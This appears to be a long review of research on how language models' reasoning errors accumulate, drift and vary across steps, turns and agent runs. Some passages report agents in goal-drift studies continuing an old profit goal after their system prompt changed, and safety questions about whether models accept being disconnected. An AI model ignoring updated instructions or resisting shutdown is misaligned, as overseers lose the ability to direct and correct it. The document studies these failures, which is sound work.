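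### How errors grow or shrink from step to step

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why extra steps can do harm. They treat the correct answer as a point y* and the model's current belief as another point m. At step k, the model poses a sub-question and receives evidence g_k, then moves its belief part of the way:

g_k = α_k (y* − m_(k−1)) + ε_k

m_k = m_(k−1) + γ_k g_k

The three quantities that matter are:

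- α_k, the *alignment*, describes how well the step targets what is still wrong. It is 1 for a perfectly aimed question, 0 for an irrelevant one and negative for one that leads away from the answer.
- ε_k is random noise in answering the sub-question. It averages zero and has variance σ².
- γ_k, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the model gives to the new evidence.

Suppose the right answer is 10, the current belief is 6, the weight is 0.5 and there is no noise. With α = 0.8, the evidence is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the belief moves by half of that to 7.6. The error shrinks from 4 to 2.4. With α = −0.2, the evidence is −0.8, the belief moves to 5.6 and the error grows to 4.4. If e_k = m_k − y* is the error after step k, the general relation is:

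e_k = (1 − γ_k α_k) e_(k−1) − γ_k ε_k

Each step multiplies the previous error by a factor that depends on aim and weight, and adds some noise. In this example, the squared error starts at b_0 = 1, with γ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.2 throughout. With α = 0.8, the expected squared error after each step is 0.36 times the previous value plus 0.05. With α = −0.2, it is 1.21 times the previous value plus 0.05.

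| Steps | α = 0.8 | α = −0.2 | α = 0.8, with an added 0.02 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 1.260 | 0.430 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 1.575 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.121 | 1.955 | 0.181 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 2.416 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 2.973 | 0.184 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 3.648 | 0.200 |

On this account, a long chain of reasoning helps if its steps address the right question. The error then falls toward about 0.08, where the noise added at each step balances the correction. If the steps address the wrong question, the error grows without limit.

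The recursion is an analogy rather than a measurement. A rule such as "three squares, then one down" is not a point in space, and Jin and colleagues do not estimate α, γ or σ² for any model. They also attribute most of the observed errors to the noise term ε, which they assume has no preferred direction. Yet about half of the errors they counted were misused arithmetic, which looks more like a consistent error in direction than random noise.

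### Is there a best length?

The paper's main theorem states that the expected error always falls up to some number of steps N* and rises afterwards, so that an optimal length exists. With constant α and γ, the formula for the error after N steps is

E(N) = b_0 ρ^(2N) + σ²γ² (1 − ρ^(2N)) / (1 − ρ²) + Δ(N), where ρ = 1 − γα

The first term is what remains of the original error, and the second is accumulated noise. Δ(N) is the extra error that arises because the alignment varies from step to step.

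The first two terms cannot produce a U-shaped curve. One falls and the other rises, but their sum moves steadily toward σ²γ²/(1 − ρ²), which is 0.078 in the example. A chain's error therefore falls at every step if it starts above that value and rises at every step if it starts below it.

Any upturn must therefore come from Δ(N). If Δ(N) were 0.02N, for instance, the error would reach its minimum at four steps, as in the last column of the table. But nothing in the paper justifies such growth. The theorem assumes that Δ(N) never decreases, and the appendix describes it as increasing without deriving this. The proof also relies on the noise term growing without limit, although the next lemma gives that term a finite upper limit. In the example with α = 0.8 and no Δ(N), the lemma's formula gives a best length of three steps, where the error is 0.121, but a fourth step would lower the error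 to 0.094.

The paper's other assumptions determine Δ(N) for a constant weight. Suppose the alignment is 0.6 or 1.0 with equal probability at each step, so that it still averages 0.8. Each step then multiplies the expected squared error by 0.37 instead of 0.36 and adds 0.05 as before. The extra error Δ(N) is 0.010 after one step, 0.008 after two and 0.005 after three, and it keeps shrinking toward 0.001. The total error falls at every step, so variable alignment does not create an optimal length here.

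The error can rise again if something changes partway through, such as the alignment of the steps. If the first four steps have an alignment of 0.8 and later ones have −0.2, the error falls to 0.094, then rises to 0.163 and 0.248. Drift would look like this in these equations, but the theorem excludes it by assuming that every step has the same average alignment. The proof therefore adds nothing to the mixed experimental evidence on whether longer reasoning hurts.

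### Three ways to constrain the reasoning

Jin and colleagues then tested three changes to the prompt, one for each broad class of error. The first is a template with three phases: list the elements of the game, propose candidate rules, and verify them. The second, which the paper describes as worked examples, steers the model away from numerical shortcuts. The third limits the output to 1,000 tokens and tells the model to stop once the answer is clear. The average scores on the six special chess rules, in percent, were:

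| Model | No change | Template | Worked examples | Token limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 22 | 45 | 30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 18 | 36 | 17 | 41 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 11 | 14 | 31 | 18 | 30 |
| QwQ | 9 | 10 | 23 | 14 | 22 |

The paper's headline gain is 20–40% on the first three special rules in chess and dice. In chess, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained at least that much on all three, but QwQ gained only 5 to 19 points. Combining all three changes sometimes produced lower scores than using the worked examples alone. On the mirror-jump rule, QwQ rose from 20.0% to 34.7% with the worked examples alone, but only to 20.7% with all three changes. Grok-3-Mini scored 36.7% on the same rule with the worked examples alone and 27.3% with all three changes.

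The template is the most structured of the three and includes a step for the check that the failed chains lacked, yet it made the least difference for three of the four models. The models may have written out this step without doing the check, since nothing outside the model enforced it.

The token limit raised o3's average by 13 points. This is the most direct evidence that free-form reasoning hurt performance, because the same model did better when it wrote less. But o3 still scored well below GPT-4o's 41%, and DeepSeek-R1 gained only 3 points, so excess length explains at most part of the gap.

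It is harder to determine what the worked examples changed. The prompt in the appendix contains no solved game. It is a first-person monologue about noticing patterns and testing them against earlier cases, and it ends with "there's no need for math here". It also mentions alternating colours, which hints at a special rule in poker, and includes a question about whether changes centre on a pivot, which hints at the mirror jump in chess. The template gives "a prime number sequence" as an example of a shared property, which nearly reveals the poker rule about primes. Hints cannot explain every gain, because the monologue also raised o3's score from 5% to 47% on "three squares, then one down", which the prompt does not mention. The detailed results cover only the reasoning models, though, so GPT-4o might have gained from the same prompt.

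The combined prompt also raised o3's score on 20 of the 2024 AIME problems from 45% to 65%, a difference of four problems. The starting score is oddly low, well below R1-Zero's score on the same competition. The gain may reflect how the researchers ran the test more than a change in the reasoning.

### How to tell whether a model has found the rule

GPT-4o judged whether each inferred rule matched the true one, by majority vote over three tries. Three people checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them. This is reassuring, but every rule they checked came from o3, so the check did not test whether GPT-4o was lenient toward its own answers, which matters when comparing GPT-4o with o3. The perfect agreement is also unusual. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests rule induction with text games, had a model and two people score 99 explanations from 0 to 2. On a scale where 1 is perfect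 agreement, the model's agreement with the two people was 0.84 and 0.79, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.795.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* also measures whether a model completes tasks efficiently, which matters because stating a rule and acting on it are separate abilities. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, found that models often handle new cases correctly without inferring the correct rule, by relying on the most similar examples they have observed. In the chess game, a model that had seen the black piece go from n2 to n4 could predict a similar jump from m2 to m4 without working out the rule "three squares, then one down". This works for cases close to the examples, but nothing indicates where it will stop working.

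How well models seem to infer rules also depends on which rules are tested. The Decoder's *AI language models ace inductive reasoning but struggle with deductive tasks* describes a study in which models, without chain-of-thought prompting, were impressive at deriving rules but weaker at applying them, for instance when calculating in non-decimal number systems. This seems to contradict the results on the special rules, but models in the game study also did very well when the rules were simple. Real evidence adds a further difficulty because some of the examples may be wrong, so a model has to decide whether an exception refutes the rule or is an error in the data. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes this difficulty in its tests.

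Reasoning can also help models generalise, as it did for most of the models in *CL-bench*. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) explains one way this can happen. Suppose a model has trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10 and addition. It has never seen 7 × 26, but it can split the problem into 7 × 2 × 10 and 7 × 6, then add 140 and 42 to get 182. Written steps help the model solve a new problem here because it has a correct way to split it. In the hidden-rule games, the model has to find the right questions for itself, and if it starts by looking for primes in the coordinates, careful reasoning afterwards helps little.

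## Do errors accumulate over long tasks, and are they random or systematic?

Errors accumulate over long tasks, but seldom at the steady rate that simple arithmetic predicts, because models sometimes correct their mistakes and one mistake sometimes makes the next more likely. The errors are partly random and partly systematic, and the random share tends to be larger on questions that take models longer to answer. Asking again can expose a random error, but the model will usually repeat a systematic one.

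### The arithmetic of independent steps

If a model's errors are independent and it never repairs them, its chance of completing t steps without error is p^t, where p is its chance of getting a single step right. Over 100 steps, this gives the 37% mentioned earlier at 99% per step, but about 90% at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

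H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of H = 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, H rises to 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though accuracy on single steps improves by less than one percentage point.

Errors need not keep accumulating if the model can fix them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 20% chance of fixing the mistake at each later step. In the long run it will be free of error about 95% of the time, because 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) is about 0.95.

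Now suppose the model never corrects its mistakes, and its error rate rises from 1% to 5% after the first one. The expected number of mistakes in 100 steps rises from 1 to about 2.5. The chance of finishing without a mistake is still 37%, because the error rate rises only after the first mistake. This increase therefore matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a mistake or two.

### Models that see their own mistakes

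Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that is hard only because it is long. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model receives a word and adds that word's number to a running total. The model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would not have happened until turn 69. The models could look up words and add two numbers almost perfectly when they did these tasks separately, so the difficulty came from combining them while keeping track of the total.

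Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a clean history, the models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length alone. The more wrong totals the history contained, the worse they did, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean history but still did worse when the history contained errors.

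Self-conditioning is consistent with the view that models predict likely text, because another mistake is a likely continuation of a record full of mistakes. But it cannot cause the first mistake in a run, so it does not explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early.

Training a model to reason seems to stop its earlier errors from making later ones more likely. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn. Prompting models without this training to think step by step did not remove the effect, and neither did telling them to recheck their earlier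 totals.

Reasoning also greatly lengthened the task that a model could complete in a single reply. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could carry out up to 2,176 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 up to 432, Grok 4 up to 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 120. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning first, could not get beyond six. If the steps were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, accumulated errors would rarely spoil a chain of a few hundred steps, at least on work this simple.

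Evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents, models that act through tools over many steps. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They looked for descriptions of repeated mistakes, but an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the same difficulty remains.

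### Instructions that arrive over several turns

People often explain what they want a piece at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one word problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals over later turns that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model may attempt an answer at any turn, and the conversation ends as soon as one is right.

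Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, scores were on average 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it whole. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their performance with the whole instruction, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop. Two turns were enough to cause it in the two models tested for this.

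Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and measured *aptitude*, the score in the best tenth of runs, and *unreliability*, the gap between the best and worst tenths. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On tasks with only right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in two or three runs out of ten still gets full marks for aptitude, so this measure misses much of the decline. It does show that the models could often still do the task, though they succeeded in some conversations and failed in others. Some of this variation came from changes in the simulated user's wording, but much of it remained when the researchers made both the model and the simulated user as predictable as the software allows.

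The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions and then hold on to the resulting answer. In Jay's case, a model might assume that no snowballs melt, work out three hours and later fail to revise this. Repeating the instructions helped, but only in part. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | Same, with a final recap | Same, with all earlier pieces repeated each turn |
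|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

After the recap, the last message contained everything the model needed, but the model still did much worse than one that had seen only a message like that. The earlier turns were evidently still influencing the model.

The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning stops self-conditioning, but the tasks differ. Each turn of the running-total task gives the model its exact next step, whereas Jay's problem requires the model to notice that one of its own earlier assumptions was wrong. Reasoning models also wrote replies a third longer, so they had more chances to make assumptions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

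### Drift in long agent runs

The bleakest recent results come from Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, who tested nine models on four artificial tasks. In one of them, the agent follows a hidden chain of links and has to inspect each point to find the next. If steps were independent, the success rate over 16 steps would be the square of the rate over 8. The last column of the table gives this prediction:

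| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The three larger models failed sooner than independent errors would predict. In the long runs on Mittal's tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. In 21% of runs, the software could not read at least one reply as a valid action, so some of this was not faulty reasoning.

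Mittal nevertheless concludes that success follows the p^t formula, which fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. That formula assumes a constant error rate, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that errors become more frequent. The projections are also hard to follow. Mittal projects 42% success over 8 steps from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. The measured scores are more useful than the formula, though they appear to come from only 15 runs each, and the models are small or old by 2026 standards.

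Trimming the conversation history also had opposite effects in the two studies. In Sinha and colleagues' task, Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, but in Mittal's tasks, performance fell faster with a shortened history. Sinha and colleagues' task was to keep a running total, which requires only the previous total from the history, so cutting older turns removes past mistakes without removing anything the model needs. In other tasks, the deleted text may include working that the model still needs.

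A long run can also go wrong abruptly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection to how full the model's context window was. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports that performance fell sharply as tasks lengthened, based on more than 3,100 runs by newer models (GPT-5 variants and Claude 4).

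Agents may also drift from their goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profit from a simulated stock portfolio, while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. The drift score is essentially the share of the money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the seven newer models and variants stayed at or near zero.

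The researchers then let the newer models take over from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The continued drift resembles self-conditioning, except that another model made the mistakes in the history.

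Some of what counts as drift in this study may be a failure to correct inherited investments. When the goal changed partway through a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Stating explicitly that the whole budget must serve the goal removed nearly all of GPT-5-mini's drift in the takeover test, but made little difference to most other models.

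In another test, the history was the models' own. They pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually followed the new instruction, as did the GPT and Gemini models. A long record of consistent behaviour can therefore outweigh an instruction, but this varies a good deal between models.

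### Growth in the length of tasks

Models now complete much longer tasks than they used to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises METR's 2025 results, in which models almost always completed tasks that take people under about four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take over about four hours. The length of task that models could complete half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

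Those figures are out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

If failure were equally likely in every minute of human work, the increase from 60 to 320 minutes would mean the risk per minute fell from about 1.2% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Mittal is right that any fixed error rate eventually ruins a long enough task, but this is no reason to expect failure at a particular length when the error rate keeps falling. However, METR's tasks are mostly software and research work, in which an agent can often run its code and see whether it fails, so some of the growth may come from outside checks rather than better free-form reasoning.

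### Splitting errors into bias and variance

A falling error rate does not show whether the remaining errors are random. Hägele and colleagues designed the error-incoherence measure to test this, with AI safety in mind. A very capable AI could fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or it could be a "hot mess" whose failures serve no goal. One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed in 2023 that entities become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

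Error-incoherence is the share of error that varies between repeated attempts. Its simplest version uses squared error. Each answer becomes a row of numbers, with 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the others. Squared bias is the squared distance from the average of these rows over many attempts to the correct answer, and variance is the average squared distance from the individual rows to that average.

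Suppose option A is correct, and a model chooses A in 60% of attempts, B in 20% and C in 20%. The average answer is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the correct answer is (1, 0, 0).

Bias² = 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24

Variance = 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56

The total error is 0.80, and error-incoherence is 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. The short formula for the variance works because every row contains a single 1. Other patterns of answers give very different results:

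| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right, 10% on one wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 60% right, 20% on each of two wrong options | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 20% right, 80% on one wrong option | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

For a set of questions, error-incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. The paper's main results use a version for probabilities, in which most models give a probability for each option. The squared-error version showed similar patterns.

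Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included the multiple-choice benchmarks GPQA and MMLU, as well as SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software and unit tests check the fixes. The models were also asked safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. In one example, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a safety question on almost every attempt.

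### Longer attempts at the same question

The researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average and divided them into groups of equal size. Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning on the multiple-choice and safety questions, and with the number of actions the agent took on SWE-bench.

Difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a model always gets 95 out of 100 easy questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 5, so its error-incoherence is 0. On harder questions it may be right some of the time, as in the 60% example, and its error-incoherence is then 0.70. Models also reason for longer about harder questions, so length and error-incoherence would rise together.

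To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether they were longer or shorter than the median. The longer attempts were substantially more error-incoherent on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although their accuracy was similar. When accuracy is the same, higher error incoherence means that the failures are less consistent, for instance because the wrong answers are spread over more options.

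This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that length is the cause. A model that gets confused on one attempt may write more and also reach an unusual answer. The same problem affects comparisons of accuracy at natural lengths. It may also be that a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can do so for almost any option. The extra variety in answers would then come from the question, not from a breakdown in the model's reasoning.

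Setting a larger reasoning budget is closer to an experiment, and it had the opposite effect. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself made errors random, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives models more chances to go back and correct mistakes.

### Model size and averaging

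Larger models made fewer errors, but the remaining errors were not consistently more or less random. For Qwen3 models on MMLU, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama3 did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

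The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a simple procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance). They apparently learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably. Nobody knows whether models a million times larger, trained on language, behave the same way.

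The third piece of evidence about intelligence is a 2023 survey in which one group ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Only 11 people did the ranking, and their impressions of a company or an animal have little bearing on errors in multiple-choice tests.

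Averaging had the clearest effect. The researchers took 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the 60% example, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.56 to 0.14 and leave the squared bias at 0.24. Averaging would not help a model that always gives the same wrong answer, because its answers have no variance to reduce.

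### What critics object to

Critics object that error-incoherence can rise while a model improves. When a model in the table above goes from 60% right to 90% right, its total error falls to a quarter of what it was and its variance to less than a third, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.70 to 0.90. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The measure only describes how a model's errors are distributed, although the word "incoherence" suggests confused reasoning.

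Hägele and colleagues accept part of this. Their revised summary refers to the incoherence of errors and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They also say they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. This is reasonable for predicting the kind of failure that remains in a very good model, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the model, because total error matters more for that decision.

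Another objection is that the measure merges different kinds of failure. An agent may forget an instruction it read long ago, fail to look for a fact it needs, or have everything it needs and still choose badly. All three can vary between attempts and so raise the variance. One proposed test is to repeat the instruction just before the decision and see whether the failure disappears. Hägele and colleagues did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that describing incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an open problem.

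The broadest dispute is about safety. Hägele and colleagues regard their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics reply that a consistently wrong answer to a science question reflects a lack of ability rather than the model's goals. This objection is strong for GPQA and MMLU, where a model can be consistently wrong because it has learned something false. The safety questions are more relevant, but they record a model's statements about itself, not its behaviour.

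### Which errors can resampling fix?

High error-incoherence could come from arithmetic slips or guessing, so it is not in itself evidence of drift. For someone using a model, it is mainly useful for judging whether more attempts will help. If 60% of attempts are right and the rest are scattered, the most common answer over many attempts will almost certainly be right. But if 20% are right and 80% share one wrong answer, taking the most common answer is worse than making a single attempt, because it will be wrong almost every time instead of 80% of the time.

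Approximate associations can produce the second pattern. When a model gives the classic answer of 3/4 to the altered ant puzzle, more attempts will probably repeat it. Switching to another company's model may not help, because models from three companies gave that answer. If a distractor misleads a model only occasionally, the errors are scattered, and more attempts can reveal them. In the lease example, if one run in five goes from the boiler to the landlord's duties and the other four count the days, a majority vote will select the answer from those four.

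Resampling is harder in a conversation or an agent's run. New replies in the same conversation all follow the same history, so an early wrong assumption can affect all of them. Laban and colleagues' results suggest that it helps to start again with all the facts in a single message. An agent cannot undo a share sale or a sent email by starting again, so it needs to catch the mistake before it acts.

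## Does telling a model how to organise its reasoning help?

A plan written into the prompt helps some models on some tasks, mostly open-ended ones, and can lower the scores of weaker models. Training on reasoning divided into clear parts has brought small gains, some of which may come from the extra text. Requiring the reasoning itself to be in JSON or a similar format often lowers accuracy, although several newer models lose little or nothing. In all these cases the structure is only text, so the model still writes every step and nothing outside it rejects a bad one.

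### What a plan changes

A reasoning plan, or template, tells the model which steps to take and in what order. For the lease problem, in which a tenant gave notice on 10 March and left on 2 April, a plan might read:

1. State the question and the rule that decides it.
2. List the facts that the rule refers to, and no others.
3. Apply the rule to those facts.
4. Check that the conclusion uses only the facts in step 2.

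A model that follows this plan writes that the lease requires 30 days' notice, lists the two dates, counts 23 days and concludes that the notice was too short. It should leave out the broken boiler, because the notice rule does not mention it.

The plan affects the model as any other text does, by changing which continuations are likely. After the words "facts that the rule refers to", a date is probably more likely than a remark about the boiler. The list then becomes part of the input for the later steps. But a model that treats the boiler as relevant can still list it in step 2, and it may miss the mistake in step 4 because it is judging its own list.

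Earlier results on such plans were mixed. Following fixed steps that ended with a check raised five open models' scores on altered puzzles. However, a three-phase template made little difference in the hidden-rule games, and prescribed steps lowered two weaker models' scores in Fan's mathematics tests.

### Plans taken from successful reasoning

In those studies, the researchers wrote the steps themselves. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) instead derived plans from reasoning that had worked. They began with 28 components of thinking from cognitive science, such as dividing a problem into parts, checking a step, working backward from a goal, and picking out the relevant details (selective attention). GPT-4.1 then marked where each component appeared in about 192,000 reasoning traces (written chains of thought) and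 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud.

The models often started building a solution at once. Reasoning forward from the given facts came first in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and in 45% on problems that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy. The pattern most associated with success on both types began instead with selective attention, which means picking out the relevant details. This is only a correlation, and a model that already understands a problem will find it easier to pick out those details.

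On 30 problems that both people and models attempted, the share of a model's trace spent checking individual steps was 71% lower when the answer was wrong than when it was right, and the share spent relating concepts to each other and to the context was higher. This fits the idea of drift toward loose associations. The wrong traces were also almost as logically coherent as the right ones, whereas people's reasoning was noticeably less coherent when it failed. Readers who judge a model's reasoning by its coherence will therefore miss many of its errors.

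The revised study found that both people and models used fewer components on ill-defined problems than on well-defined ones, and the drop was larger in people (41%) than in models (26%). People checked their progress about as much on both kinds of problem, while models checked theirs much less on ill-defined ones. These findings only partly support The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, which apparently describes an earlier version of the research and reported that models go into autopilot on messy tasks while people stay flexible.

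To turn successful traces into a plan, Li and colleagues used the following procedure for each type of problem:

1. Start with the component most associated with success among those that open correct traces.
2. Follow the links most associated with success until the chain has up to seven components.
3. Have Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the chain as instructions in ordinary language.
4. Put the instructions in front of every problem of that type.

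For dilemmas, the resulting plan has the model identify which values conflict, list the possible ways to resolve the conflict, and work out what follows from each.

The researchers tested these plans on 15 open-weight models, giving each model 50 problems of each of 11 types. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with models grouped by overall accuracy without a plan. The ill-defined types are dilemmas, case analyses and design tasks.

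| Type of problem | Weakest five models | Middle five | Strongest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined (average of three types) | −2.7 | +4.7 | +5.9 |
| Ill-defined (average of three types) | +0.8 | +2.7 | +9.7 |
| Dilemmas | +3.2 | +8.0 | +18.8 |
| Case analyses | +5.6 | +3.6 | +8.4 |
| Design tasks | −6.4 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| Logic problems | −7.2 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| All eleven types | −3.6 | +1.0 | +5.3 |

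Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding, so weak models lose more from the disruption than they gain from the plan. They conclude that the stronger models already have the necessary abilities but do not use them unless prompted.

The largest gain, on dilemmas, is the hardest to interpret because a dilemma has no correct answer. GPT-4.1 graded each response to these problems against one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. The instructions may therefore have made the answers more like Claude's without improving the reasoning. The gain of 5.9 points on well-defined problems does not have this weakness, since most of those have answers that a grader can check.

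Results for individual models are also unstable. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, the least accurate model overall, gained 21.3 points on ill-defined problems and lost 22.7 on well-defined ones. The Decoder reported a double-digit relative loss for this model on average, but the revised study shows a gain of 1.8 points.

A simpler version of the same idea is to make the model analyse a question's structure before answering it. *Advancing Reasoning with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this helps with questions that require several connected facts, and that its system works well even when part of the reasoning is corrupted. The full system also looks up information and revises its answers, so the results do not measure the value of the analysis alone.

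### Training on divided reasoning

A developer can also build the structure into the training data, so that the model organises its reasoning without instructions. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this with a million solved mathematics problems in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*. They cut each chain of thought at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" and labelled each piece as an attempt. They then had Llama-70B-Instruct summarise each attempt in a sentence or two, and labelled the summary as the attempt's outcome. In the bakery problem, the model might subtract the six returned loaves, notice the mistake and add them instead. That working would be labelled as an attempt, and "74 loaves are left" as its outcome. The hope is that later steps will draw on the outcomes rather than on superseded working.

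The researchers trained two models on this data and compared them with the same models trained on the original, undivided chains. Llama-Nemotron-8B averaged 73.6% across seven mathematics tests with the new data and 71.0% with the original chains, a relative gain of 3.66%. A version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.7% and 63.6% respectively, a relative gain of 8.08%.

Most of Qwen's gain comes from two very small tests. Its score rose from 33.3% to 53.3% on the 2024 AIME, which is six more problems out of 30, and from 75.0% to 87.5% on another competition, AMC23, which is five more out of 40. On the other five tests, the average gain was only 0.7 points.

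The summaries also make the training text longer, which might help by itself. To test this, Sarwar and colleagues trained Llama-Nemotron-8B on a control version in which a meaningless symbol replaced every summary token. This model averaged 72.2%, a relative gain of 1.69%, so nearly half of the benefit did not depend on the summaries' content. The remaining difference, between 73.6% with real summaries and 72.2% with meaningless ones, comes almost entirely from two AIME problems and one AMC23 problem. On the other five tests, the model trained on real summaries scored only about 0.1 points higher on average. This is very weak evidence that the content of the summaries matters.

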